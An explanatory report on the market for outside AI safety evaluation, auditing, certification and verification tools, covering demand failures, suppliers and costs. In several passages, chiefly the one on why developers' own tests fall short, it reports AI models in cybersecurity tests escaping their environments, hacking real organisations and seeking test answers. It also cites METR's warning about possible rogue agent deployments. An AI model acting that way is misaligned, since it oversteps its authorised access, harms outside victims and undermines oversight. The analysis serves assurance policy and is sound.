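# The market for third-party AI safety evaluation, auditing and verification

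## What third-party assessors sell and why outsiders are needed

Third-party AI assessors are organisations that test, audit or certify AI systems made or used by other companies. They include nonprofits, start-ups, consulting firms and long-established certification companies. They examine both developers, which train AI models, and deployers, which use somebody else's model in their own product or work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. The few developers that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. Developers and deployers both need other people to trust their systems. Producing evidence to support that trust is called assurance, whether the company does it alone or brings in an outsider.

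### One chatbot, five services

A regional bank might launch a chatbot to answer questions about loans and fees. It would rent the underlying model from a frontier developer and add its own instructions and documents.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that assessors typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. Before releasing the model, the developer may have asked an outside group to measure how well it breaks into computers. If the score was high, the developer could train the model to refuse such requests from the public. The bank, whose concerns are narrower, might pay a tester to send the chatbot 5,000 messages, many of them attempts to get it to reveal another customer's balance, and count the leaks. The result is a measurement, say twelve leaks,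 and somebody still has to decide whether twelve is acceptable. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research stressed to NPR that it is also hard to know how far such results hold outside the conditions of the test.

An *audit* is an independent check of a company's claims, controls or practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. Suppose the bank claims that an employee reviews every conversation in which the chatbot discourages a loan application. An auditor would ask for the logs, draw a sample, interview the employees and compare what they do with the bank's written policy. For frontier developers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the job as verifying a company's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to confidential material. The paper says that frontier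 AI auditing, by this demanding definition, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The closest work it found included a review in which METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

*Certification* is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. The bank could seek a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. A certification company would issue it, because ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations. The company examines the bank's management system in an initial audit and returns regularly for as long as the bank wants to keep the certificate, as DNV's *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* describes. The certificate covers how the bank manages AI, so a certified bank's chatbot could still misquote a fee.

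*Accreditation* is formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial and works consistently, according to the international definition quoted in ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*. Britain's accreditor is UKAS, which in September 2025 was observing certification companies at work in the UK, the US, China and India before accrediting them for ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditor assesses the company that certified the bank and has no reason to test the chatbot. Accreditation is not compulsory. ISO advises customers to check for it but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

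A *verification tool* is software or hardware that lets an outsider check one specific claim about a model, a chip or a computation. Suppose an assessor tested the developer's model in March, and in June the bank wants to know whether the same model is still answering its customers. Today the bank would mostly have to ask the developer. With a verification tool, it could check for itself, for instance by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the tested model and the one now in use. Brundage and colleagues describe a more ambitious idea, still under research, in which chips would prove that a training run stayed below a limit on computing power without revealing how the developer trained the model.

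### Who buys and who sells

The market has four segments. The one in the news is *assessment of frontier developers*. Its customers are the developers, and its suppliers include METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; SecureBio, which measures models' capabilities in biology; and Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests their hacking skills. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, says its members use outsiders to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement their own expertise. The developers do not always pay for this work. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies, and Tech Policy Press notes that philanthropy has helped to fill the funding gap for independent assessment. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test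 new models. Large consulting firms have begun to enter the market too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's.

*Testing and protection software for deployers* is a more ordinary software business. The bank buys one program to test its chatbot with many hostile messages before launch, and perhaps another to screen live conversations. Start-ups such as Lakera and Protect AI were early sellers, and larger security companies have since bought both. The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026) from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, sorts vendors into policy and compliance, technical assessment, auditing, and consulting, though it notes that many work across several categories.

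Many of the same deployers also buy *audit and certification* because they need something to show a customer, a regulator or a business partner. DNV says an ISO certificate can be a "ticket for trade", because some companies will deal only with certified suppliers. Most sellers are firms that certified factories and computer security long before they certified AI. The first seven firms to come close to UKAS accreditation were Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK, and twelve more had applied. BSI also sells a service that examines a system's algorithms, models and data to check that it performs as intended.

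*Technical verification tools* barely have a market yet. Some Nvidia processors can issue a signed report on their own hardware and firmware, and research groups and small start-ups are working on harder checks. The likely buyers are developers that need to prove their claims and governments that want proof. For now, most of the money is for research. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set aside £11 million for new assurance methods in general, and Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and developers to fund the research that the most demanding audits would need.

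### Why a developer's own tests do not settle the matter

Developers test their models heavily and know them better than any outside assessor could, but outsiders are limited in what they can conclude from the results.

Economists use the term *information asymmetry* when one side of a deal knows something important that the other cannot easily find out, as when the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox slips. A frontier developer is in the seller's position. It knows under what conditions it ran a test and whether it softened or left out a bad result, and Brundage and colleagues observe that published material rarely lets outsiders tell. The developer also gains from a good result, since a bad one can delay a launch. Even if nobody lies, safety staff under a deadline may narrow a test or approve a model early, and a close-knit team may stop asking awkward questions. Careful developers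 lose as well, because a careless rival can make the same claims while spending less.

Publishing more would help, but developers have good reason to keep some details confidential, such as exactly how a model might help someone build a weapon. An assessor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that readers can rely on if they trust the assessor.

A developer and its customers might be content with the amount of testing they have, but a flaw that the testing missed might still harm a stranger. This is an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. Similarly, a driver who puts off replacing worn brakes saves money, while pedestrians bear part of the risk.

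In July 2026 an intruder spent days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, according to the programmer Willison's (2026) log of such incidents. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, with their usual refusals reduced. The models found an unknown flaw in the software connecting their closed test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach.

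The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment belonging to Irregular, its outside evaluation partner, gave them a connection. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time of the report, and neither had noticed the break-in.

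In August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew about these failures only because the companies had chosen to reveal them. Freedman has a stake in the conclusion because he heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed verifiers. The claim was also a little too strong. Hugging Face had announced its breach before OpenAI came forward. Meta's case, in which a model hacked another company during testing, became public when Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter. Meta then confirmed it.

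Later events made their claim less accurate as worded but supported its main point. Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google made sure that the three companies knew but did not tell the public, reasoning that the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised that the targets were real. It confirmed the breaches in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* uncovered them (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). That same month, three outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a distribution service for software written in the Ruby language, in May. Willison notes that OpenAI had not disclosed that attack. So the public learned of incidents from an alert victim, a leak and a few persistent researchers, as well as from the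 companies' own disclosures. None of these other sources had a duty to look or a right to see the records. Google's reasons for not telling the public may have been sound, but nobody outside the company had a chance to assess them.

The incidents are awkward for assessors too, since they show that an outsider free of the developer's particular interests is not necessarily careful. Irregular's environment was involved in the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and in an OpenAI case separate from the Hugging Face breach. The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident in late July. It had deliberately given AI agents internet access for its hacking tests, and in 19 instances across 122 attempts the agents took unsanctioned action online, some of it against real people.

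Freedman and Hadfield draw a comparison with aircraft, pointing out that Boeing would not be alone in deciding whether a plane with a structural problem could fly. But formal oversight can still leave most of the judgement to the company. Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX disasters as a warning about regulators who leave too much of the certifying to the manufacturer.

Demand for outside assessors still rose. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic opened talks with METR about a review that would include every transcript. NPR reported that by late September both companies had said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators. By then, six large companies had also promised in a White House accord to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

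### A service that buyers struggle to judge

AI assessment is close to a pure *credence good*, the economists' term for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. If an assessor passes a bank's chatbot and nothing goes wrong for a year, the bank still cannot tell whether the assessor was thorough or the bank was lucky. In 2025 the UK government found that the quality of British firms' AI assurance services was unclear, and that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS.

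Buyers' expertise does not solve this problem. Anthropic and Google were among the most technically able companies in the world, yet from April until the reviews of late July they did not notice that a test they had commissioned from Irregular was running on the open internet. A regional bank is therefore unlikely to be able to judge its auditor's work without help.

### Gaps left by a platform provider

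The developer is the bank's *platform provider*, a company whose product others build on and whose decisions determine what they can see and do. Microsoft has the same role with Windows. A *gap left by a platform provider* is something users need that the provider could supply but doesn't. For years Microsoft did not build the virus protection users needed into Windows, and independent firms sold it to them. The bank similarly needs a filter to block messages that trick its chatbot into ignoring instructions. The developer could include a good one in the service it already sells, but as long as it doesn't, other firms can sell one.

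This business lasts only while the developer doesn't offer the same service itself, and the four segments are not equally exposed to that risk. A filter or a testing program is a product that a developer can build. An outsider's opinion of the developer is harder to replace, because the developer cannot be independent of itself, however good its tests are. It can still offer substitutes that some buyers may find good enough, such as fuller reports of its own testing or an exchange of assessments with a competitor, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The developer also controls access to its models, and an outside opinion of them is worth little without that access.

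## Why buyers purchase less assurance than would be worth its cost

A company that voluntarily hires an assessor pays the whole bill but gets only part of the benefit. The rest goes to its customers and to people a faulty system might have harmed. As a result, some assessments that would be worth more than they cost never take place.

### An audit that nobody buys

Suppose an audit of a developer's model costs $1 million. It is worth $600,000 to the developer, which would learn of a few faults before launch and reassure some customers. It isn't worth more because the developer's own testers would have found most of the faults anyway. The audit is worth another $2 million to everyone else, because banks that rent the model could do less checking of their own and the public would face less risk of harm. The total benefit is $2.6 million, well above the cost, but the developer doesn't buy the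 audit because its own share of the benefit is less than the price.

One demanding customer can change the decision. If a large bank refuses to sign without the audit, and its contract would earn the developer a profit of 0.5, the audit is worth 1.1 to the developer, which now buys it. If a regional bank whose contract would earn 0.05 makes the same demand, the developer will give up the contract rather than pay for the audit. Even the large bank must be ready to walk away and able to recognise a good audit. If it would accept a superficial audit that costs 0.2, the developer will buy that instead, and strangers may benefit very little.

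### Customers, laws and courts

*Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published in March 2026 by the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, names regulation, liability and market expectations as the drivers of demand, and concludes that demand still falls short of what assurance is worth. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, agrees that none of the three yet raises demand enough. Wahl works for Armilla, which insures AI systems and would gain from a larger assurance market.

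Unlike the large bank in the example, real customers often supply no commercial incentive, because many organisations have no clear picture of what can go wrong or don't know that outside assessors exist, as Wahl notes. Few have learned from a failure of their own. Roughly 8% of the about 500 organisations surveyed for McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reported an AI incident. Consumers also put little pressure on businesses. In focus groups that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), 35 members of the public judged technology largely by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. DSIT concluded that consumers' purchases give businesses no clear signal about which risks matter. Most companies that did buy assurance wanted to protect their reputations, a motive that doesn't cover harms that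 would never reach the news.

Regulation can make audits compulsory, and even the prospect of a law can make an early audit worthwhile. But the rules differ between countries and keep changing, and Wahl finds many organisations waiting to see what they will have to do. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that California enacted its law on independent verification organisations only in September 2026. A legal requirement also needs an agreed standard to audit against. McKinsey found that the perceived influence of some regulatory frameworks had declined, and took this as a sign that companies now invest in trust for business reasons. It could also mean that they expect less from regulators.

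Courts can give developers a reason to buy audits by holding them liable for harm. If half of the 2 in the example is harm avoided, and the developer expected to pay for half of that harm, the audit would save it another 0.5, enough to make the audit worth buying. Current law gives developers little reason to expect to pay for harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the law does not focus on liability for harm, unlike a bill the governor vetoed a year earlier. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer.

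Sources disagree about how much customers could achieve alone. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) cites earlier research that found market forces might be a strong incentive. But the institute's interviewees thought the incentive insufficient without regulation and, in particular, liability, Computer Weekly reported. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports similar views from a workshop in Glasgow in March 2026, where 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps. Asked for promising remedies, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose public registers and incident reporting. Many attendees work in assurance and would profit from a legal requirement to buy it.

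### Four barriers

DSIT also commissioned an economic study of the British market from the consultancy Frontier Economics. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* names four barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. Frontier derived the list from economic theory and the features of the market, and its interviewees agreed that both supply and demand were below their potential. The evidence is better for some of the barriers than for others.

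*Information asymmetry* is the best-supported explanation. DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders found that 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK rules. Buyers who don't know the services are poorly placed to choose between suppliers. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, found that government bodies struggled to judge the quality of assessors. Many adapted their own procedures instead. Some buyers assumed that every system they bought had already been through assurance, which would give them no reason to pay for more.

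Assessors also lack information that they need from their clients. The UK government reported in 2025 that some firms would not share it, for fear of exposing commercial secrets or weakening their security. A firm considering an audit therefore has to weigh these risks as well as the assessor's fee.

*Positive externalities* account for much of the 2 in the example. The evidence for this barrier comes mostly from cases. Hugging Face, for instance, had no say in how OpenAI checked its test environment before the July break-in. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* (2026) argues that smaller deployers typically cannot afford an evaluation tailored to their system, and that their failures then spread to others. Resaro sells such evaluations. DSIT says that a company checking its own AI may tolerate more risk than its users would, and so misjudge how much to spend on assurance.

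*Uncertainty about the AI market* gives buyers a reason to wait. A company that pays for an audit this year may need a different one under next year's law. In DSIT's survey, 43% of firms said they had a limited understanding of both the UK's approach to regulation and those of other countries. The technology is also changing, and a system that was good enough at launch may not stay that way. Yet assessors told Partnership on AI that clients requested monitoring after launch less than any other service. Uncertainty also discourages suppliers. Karner and colleagues found that suppliers had little incentive to develop services for defence when they couldn't tell whether a project would continue past its pilot.

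*Coordination failure* means that a group would gain by acting together but no member gains by acting alone. Suppose ten regional banks rent the model and each would gain 0.1 from the audit. If each paid 0.04, together they would cover the developer's shortfall of 0.4, and each would still gain 0.06. But each bank would prefer that the others paid, and all ten would have to agree on what the auditor should check. If each demanded its own audit instead, the ten audits would cost 10 in total.

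Buyers find it hard to agree on what they want while the field lacks common terms. One person told Karner and colleagues that assurance meant "different things to different people", from narrow technical tests to whole compliance programmes. In DSIT's survey, 31% cited the lack of international standard terms as an obstacle. Buyers haven't settled on a certificate either. A-LIGN, an audit firm, found that 56% of the UK and Irish organisations it surveyed planned to pursue ISO/IEC 42001 and 55% were looking at an AI scheme from HITRUST, a certification body with roots in American health care, so some must be considering both. None of this proves that buyers would pool their money if they agreed on terms, so the evidence for this barrier is the weakest of the four.

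We also can't tell from these barriers how much worthwhile assurance goes unbought. DSIT estimated that possible demand in Britain exceeds current sales by £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, but this wide range measures what customers might spend, which could be more or less than what society would gain. Buyers may also be right to refuse some tools. A World Privacy Forum review cited by DSIT found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics. Partnership on AI expects demand to grow as the quality of assessors improves.

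### Would good companies volunteer?

A well-known argument implies that the market should need less help than this. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, showed how good sellers could force the rest to reveal their quality. Suppose that the quality of AI products is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that customers pay whatever they believe a product is worth. If all sellers keep quiet, customers expect average quality and pay 50. Every seller above 50 then gains by proving its quality. Once those sellers have done so, customers know that the silent ones lie between 0 and 50 and pay them only 25. Sellers above 25 now gain by proving their quality, which lowers the price paid to those still silent to 12.5. The process continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from revealing its quality. Economists call this *unravelling*, and if it worked for AI, developers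 would seek audits without any law requiring them.

The argument depends on several conditions, and AI assurance has trouble meeting each of them. Proof of quality must be free and believable. Sellers must know their own quality, and customers must know that sellers know it. Customers must also notice when a seller offers no proof, think worse of that seller, and agree on what counts as better.

Cost alone can stop the unravelling early. If proof costs 10, sellers below 20 stay silent. A seller at 19 would have 9 left after paying for proof but would get 10 by staying silent, because buyers pay silent sellers their average value. If proof costs 50, nobody buys it. Assessments of AI systems are often slow and expensive because assessors have to tailor them to each use. Computer security has had similar problems. The UK government cites a 2021 survey in which certification under the Common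 Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average. Many firms decided against it because of the price.

Buyers also find it hard to trust the evidence sellers give them. This evidence is often a score on a benchmark, a fixed and often public set of test questions. Resaro observes that sellers tune their products to such tests, so customers cannot tell a capable system from one that has merely learned to score well. As a result, evidence from a careful company looks much like evidence from a careless one.

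Customers also cannot easily tell why a developer has published no audit results. It may be hiding a bad result, it may have results that are too dangerous to publish, or it may never have commissioned an audit and not know what an auditor would find. A developer can keep itself ignorant by not commissioning one.

Many customers don't notice when a seller fails to disclose how well its product performs. According to Resaro, a car dealer who declined to give a crash-test rating would lose business immediately, while an AI vendor who refuses comparable information "loses nothing". In the numerical example, if proof is free but half of the customers assume that any product without it is average, a third of sellers can withhold it without losing money. The bank's buyers may also want something different from a hospital's. A medical transcription system must make fewer errors than one that takes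 notes at meetings, so no single scale from 0 to 100 ranks every product for every buyer.

Even perfect unravelling, in which competition leads every seller to disclose its quality, would leave a large gap in assurance, because sellers reveal only the qualities that customers pay for. A bank will pay more for a chatbot that doesn't leak its customers' balances, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to break into another company's systems.

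### What customers ask for and what they pay

Customers' attention seems to be the condition improving most. In A-LIGN's *2026 Compliance Benchmark Report*, four out of five organisations said that customers had asked how they managed AI risk, as did 77% in the firm's UK and Irish survey. But asking is weaker than demanding an audit, because a supplier can often answer by filling in a form. *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* cites a September 2025 survey of 136 organisations by Ethisphere, a company that promotes business ethics. Only 15% had put AI clauses in their codes of conduct for suppliers, and 14% had audited at least half of their suppliers.

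Companies are more confident about being audited themselves. Schellman (2026), another audit firm, surveyed 525 professionals at large US companies in April and May 2026 and found that 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit that day, while 27% called their governance programme fully mature. Schellman interprets the difference as overconfidence, which may be right, but a company can pass a particular audit without a fully mature programme. If the confident companies are correct, they are the ones that Grossman and Milgrom would expect to seek certificates. The 56% planning to pursue ISO/IEC 42001 fit that prediction, although planning to seek certification is weaker evidence than paying for an audit.

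The surveys contain little information about price. Schellman found that 90% of organisations had set aside money for AI governance, but its published findings give no amounts. McKinsey singles out companies that invest $25 million or more in responsible AI, a category much broader than outside audits. Buyers may also not know what their current arrangements cost. One official told Karner and colleagues that in-house assurance drew on the "free resources" of existing internal processes. Staff time costs money, but buyers don't receive an invoice for it as they do for an outside assessor's work.

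## Who the suppliers are and what their work costs

A company hiring an outside assessor seems to have plenty of choice, at least in Britain. In its 2024 report, DSIT counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance there. They employed 12,572 people and produced about £1.01 billion of gross value added. That figure is their sales minus what they paid other firms for goods and services, so their revenue would be higher.

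Most of the 524 firms are not independent assessors. The largest group is 225 AI developers. Another 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other things, 33 are companies that adopted AI and handle assurance in-house, and only 84 specialise in assurance. DSIT suggests that there may be so many developers because they know how they built and tested their models, while outsiders often struggle to find out.

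Many of the suppliers are also tiny. Specialists and developers employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or just over two each on average. The specialists produce £360 million of the value added, or £4.3 million per firm on average. Since most of them are small or very small businesses, a few larger ones probably produce much of that value.

### How the British count came about

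The figures come from the study that DSIT commissioned from Frontier Economics. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists a £159,725 award to the consultancy for work on AI assurance between November 2023 and March 2024, which appears to be this study. If so, the count describes the market as it was well before the events of 2026. In June this year, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade body techUK, still repeated the study's estimate of value added.

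Frontier Economics' *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?* describes how the consultancy had earlier counted firms that check the quality of data, using a program to collect over 2 million British businesses' own descriptions of their services. If Frontier looked for AI assurance firms in a similar way, a firm could enter the count by describing itself as one. Frontier's AI assurance count also leaves out nonprofits and universities because they don't provide commercial services, so a British charity doing METR's work would not appear in it. The UK government also gives a smaller figure, 161 "UK-based assurance firms", and acknowledges that third parties are a relatively small part of the market.

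The official projections for 2035 differ by a factor of nearly three. Frontier Economics reached £6.53 billion by assuming that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the barriers remained. The government later projected £18.8 billion by assuming that Britain would overcome the barriers to widespread use of AI, which would leave more AI to check. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the lower figure requires growth of about 18.5% a year and the higher one about 30%.

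The whole British cyber security sector produces about £9.1 billion of value added with 69,600 people, according to techUK's *Government publishes annual Cyber Security Sectoral Analysis 2026* (2026). AI assurance would have to grow to about twice that size to reach the higher projection of £18.8 billion. At its current output of about £80,000 per worker, it would need about 234,000 people. Automated testing could reduce that number considerably, but the projection still looks more like an upper limit than a forecast.

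### Why the global forecasts disagree

Commercial forecasts vary even more, mainly because they cover different products. Gartner (2026), a research firm, estimates spending on software that secures AI systems, such as filters and controls on how employees use chatbots. Global Industry Analysts' *Global Artificial Intelligence Trust, Risk and Security Management Market* and Grand View Research's *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market* cover a similar category under another name. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) covers a narrower category, software that helps companies keep track of their AI systems and comply with the law.

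By far the largest figure comes from the investment firm Juniper Ventures. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) used it in *Assuring growth* to argue for British government investment. The figure covers methods for aligning AI with its developers' goals, hardware security, labels for AI-generated content and identity systems for AI agents. Many of these technologies did not yet exist or were at an early stage.

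| Forecast | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, August 2026 | Securing AI | $2.8 billion in 2026, almost $7.7 billion in 2028 |
| Gartner, February 2026 | AI governance | $492 million in 2026, over $1 billion in 2030 |
| Global Industry Analysts | AI trust, risk and security management | $2.5 billion in 2024, $7.7 billion in 2030 |
| Grand View Research | AI trust, risk and security management | $7.44 billion in 2030 |
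| Juniper Ventures, 2024 | AI assurance technology, including future products | $1.6 billion in 2023, $276 billion in 2030 |

Juniper's market would have to more than double every year for seven years. Even Gartner's own figures are hard to reconcile. Its August forecast includes $275 million for "AI governance platforms" in 2026, little more than half of its February figure for "AI governance". The February figure may cover more than platforms, or Gartner may have lowered its estimate.

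None of these categories corresponds to outside assessment. They consist largely of software, so most would exclude a report by METR, but a filter that a bank installs and never shows to an auditor would count. The forecasts suggest that the second segment, testing and protection software for deployers, is growing quickly, but they contain very little information about spending on independent assessments of frontier developers.

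### Small nonprofits, start-ups and very large firms

The groups that assess frontier developers are mostly nonprofits and mostly small. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have turned to METR, Apollo Research and Transluce for support. METR, the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the total is not directly comparable with the 2024 figure. Spread over three years, it would come to about $24 million a year.

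METR mainly publishes research. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. Other nonprofits are more specialised, such as SecureBio, which works on biology. The field also has an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose chair works at Transluce, according to NPR.

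Vals AI, a for-profit start-up, shows how quickly a supplier can grow with investors' money. CNBC reported that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and had announced a $40 million funding round in August, almost three times the contributions METR received in 2024. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round and that revenue was eight times its 2025 level, but gave no amount for either year. Vals tests how well models do practical work in fields such as law, finance and software. Developers pay for the tests and use the results to find weaknesses, while their customers use them to choose between models. Vals can therefore reuse the same tasks, which a nonprofit investigating one company's incident usually can't.

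Other start-ups sell different skills. Irregular tests models' hacking abilities, Gray Swan looks for ways to break their safeguards, and Goodfire makes tools for studying what happens inside them. These firms compete for some of the same researchers and investors, but a developer that needs one firm's service would not necessarily see another firm's as a substitute.

The large consultancies and accounting firms already have clients, offices and capital, but they need specialists. Accenture gets its specialists from Faculty, its AI business, whose employees will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways note that Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific, which had tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic. Size also affects what a supplier sells to ordinary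 deployers. DSIT cites research by British regulators which found that larger providers tended to audit a system's whole life cycle and give tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tended to do more hands-off audits of governance.

Certification companies such as Schellman, BSI and UL Solutions sell a more repeatable service. BSI's audits of algorithms and data rely on published standards, including one for measuring bias, so it does not have to invent a method for each client. These companies have added AI to their older work, so they can sell AI audits to existing customers, such as a bank whose computer security they already check.

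### What goes into the bill

Assessors seldom publish prices, but by rough estimate, much of the money goes to expert staff. If METR spent $24 million a year and stayed at 50 people, it would spend $480,000 per person, including salaries, computing and security. At that rate, a team of three would cost $120,000 a month. OpenAI enlisted a METR group of that size, two employees and a contractor, to examine the Hugging Face breach.

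Ordinary British assurance firms have much less to spend, because their £80,000 of value added per worker has to cover both pay and profit. The UK government found that smaller firms especially struggled to attract and keep people with the right skills, which can include machine learning, law and auditing. Firms often train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of limited practical use. A firm pays for months of training before a new auditor brings in any money, and loses that investment if a developer hires the auditor away.

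*Computing* costs depend heavily on how precise an estimate the client wants. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous in 1% of runs. After 400 runs, an assessor's estimate of that rate would typically be off by about half a percentage point, or half the rate itself. Halving that error takes 1,600 runs, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. At $10 per run, the cost rises from $4,000 to $16,000 for one scenario, and from $200,000 to $800,000 for 50. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing whole systems and groups of agents, rather than just a model, adds many more sources of variation. Assessors then need more runs to reach the same precision, and each run tends to take longer.

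*Building tests* requires specialists who can write realistic tasks and judge the answers. Free public software helps assessors run the tasks, but Vals keeps its tasks secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Secrecy makes the scores more informative, but competitors have to pay their own lawyers and bankers to write another set, so the industry pays for similar work several times.

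*Secure facilities* are expensive partly because an assessor needs them before a developer will share anything confidential. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in the first part of the year. In one, attackers stole a digital key for running publicly available models. METR investigated both with its security consultants and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Even so, METR, which has fewer than 50 people, had to pay for defences against intruders who might want the secrets of much larger companies.

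Customers can sometimes lend the facilities instead, so that a supplier doesn't have to build its own. Karner and colleagues report that the defence company QinetiQ runs tests at 16 sites belonging to Britain's Ministry of Defence. But the ministry is short of secure computing too.

Assessors also have to replace tests once every new model can pass them, because those tests can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Suppose a set of hacking tasks costs $1.2 million to write. That comes to $400,000 a year if the set stays useful for three years, but $2.4 million a year if models can solve it within six months and the assessor has to keep replacing it. Certifiers have less of this problem, because a question such as whether a bank keeps a list of its AI systems stays useful even when the systems improve.

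### Six buyers or six hundred

Some of these costs are fixed. An assessor has to write its tests and secure its offices whether it has one client or a hundred. Other costs, such as the days that staff spend on a client's system, recur with every engagement. The average cost is therefore:

*average cost = fixed cost ÷ number of engagements + cost per engagement*

Suppose a supplier has fixed costs of $4.8 million a year and each engagement costs another $200,000, or somewhat less than two months of the three-person team's time. If six buyers each commission one engagement a year from this supplier, each has to pay $800,000 towards the fixed costs. The average cost per engagement is then $1 million, the price of the developer's audit in the earlier example. With 600 buyers, each would pay $8,000 towards the fixed costs, and the average would fall to $208,000.

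The difference matters most when suppliers have to share the buyers:

| Buyers | Suppliers | Engagements per supplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | $1,000,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | $1,800,000 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | $5,000,000 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | $208,000 |
| 600 | 10 | 60 | $280,000 |
| 600 | 100 | 6 | $1,000,000 |

In the market with six buyers, a second supplier adds $800,000 to every bill. In the market with 600, ten suppliers can compete and the price is only about a third higher than with one. Tests that wear out quickly widen this gap between the markets because replacing them raises fixed costs. If fixed costs doubled to $9.6 million, a lone supplier would have to charge each of its six clients another $800,000, but each of 600 clients only another $8,000.

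*Assessment of frontier developers* resembles the market with six buyers. It can probably support only one or two suppliers of each kind of test, unless donors cover the fixed costs. It can still support a small set of specialist organisations, each with few rivals, because a group that can test whether a model helps with biological weapons has to spend heavily again before it can test for deception. This arrangement is risky because a weakness in one supplier's work can affect most of the leading developers at once, as Irregular's part in incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shows.

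More frequent work would lower the average cost of an engagement even if the number of developers stayed the same. If each of the six commissioned four engagements a year, a single supplier's average cost would fall from $1 million to $400,000. Two suppliers that split the work equally would each average $600,000. The White House accord may do more to increase the supply of assessors if the signatories hire them for every major model rather than once a year.

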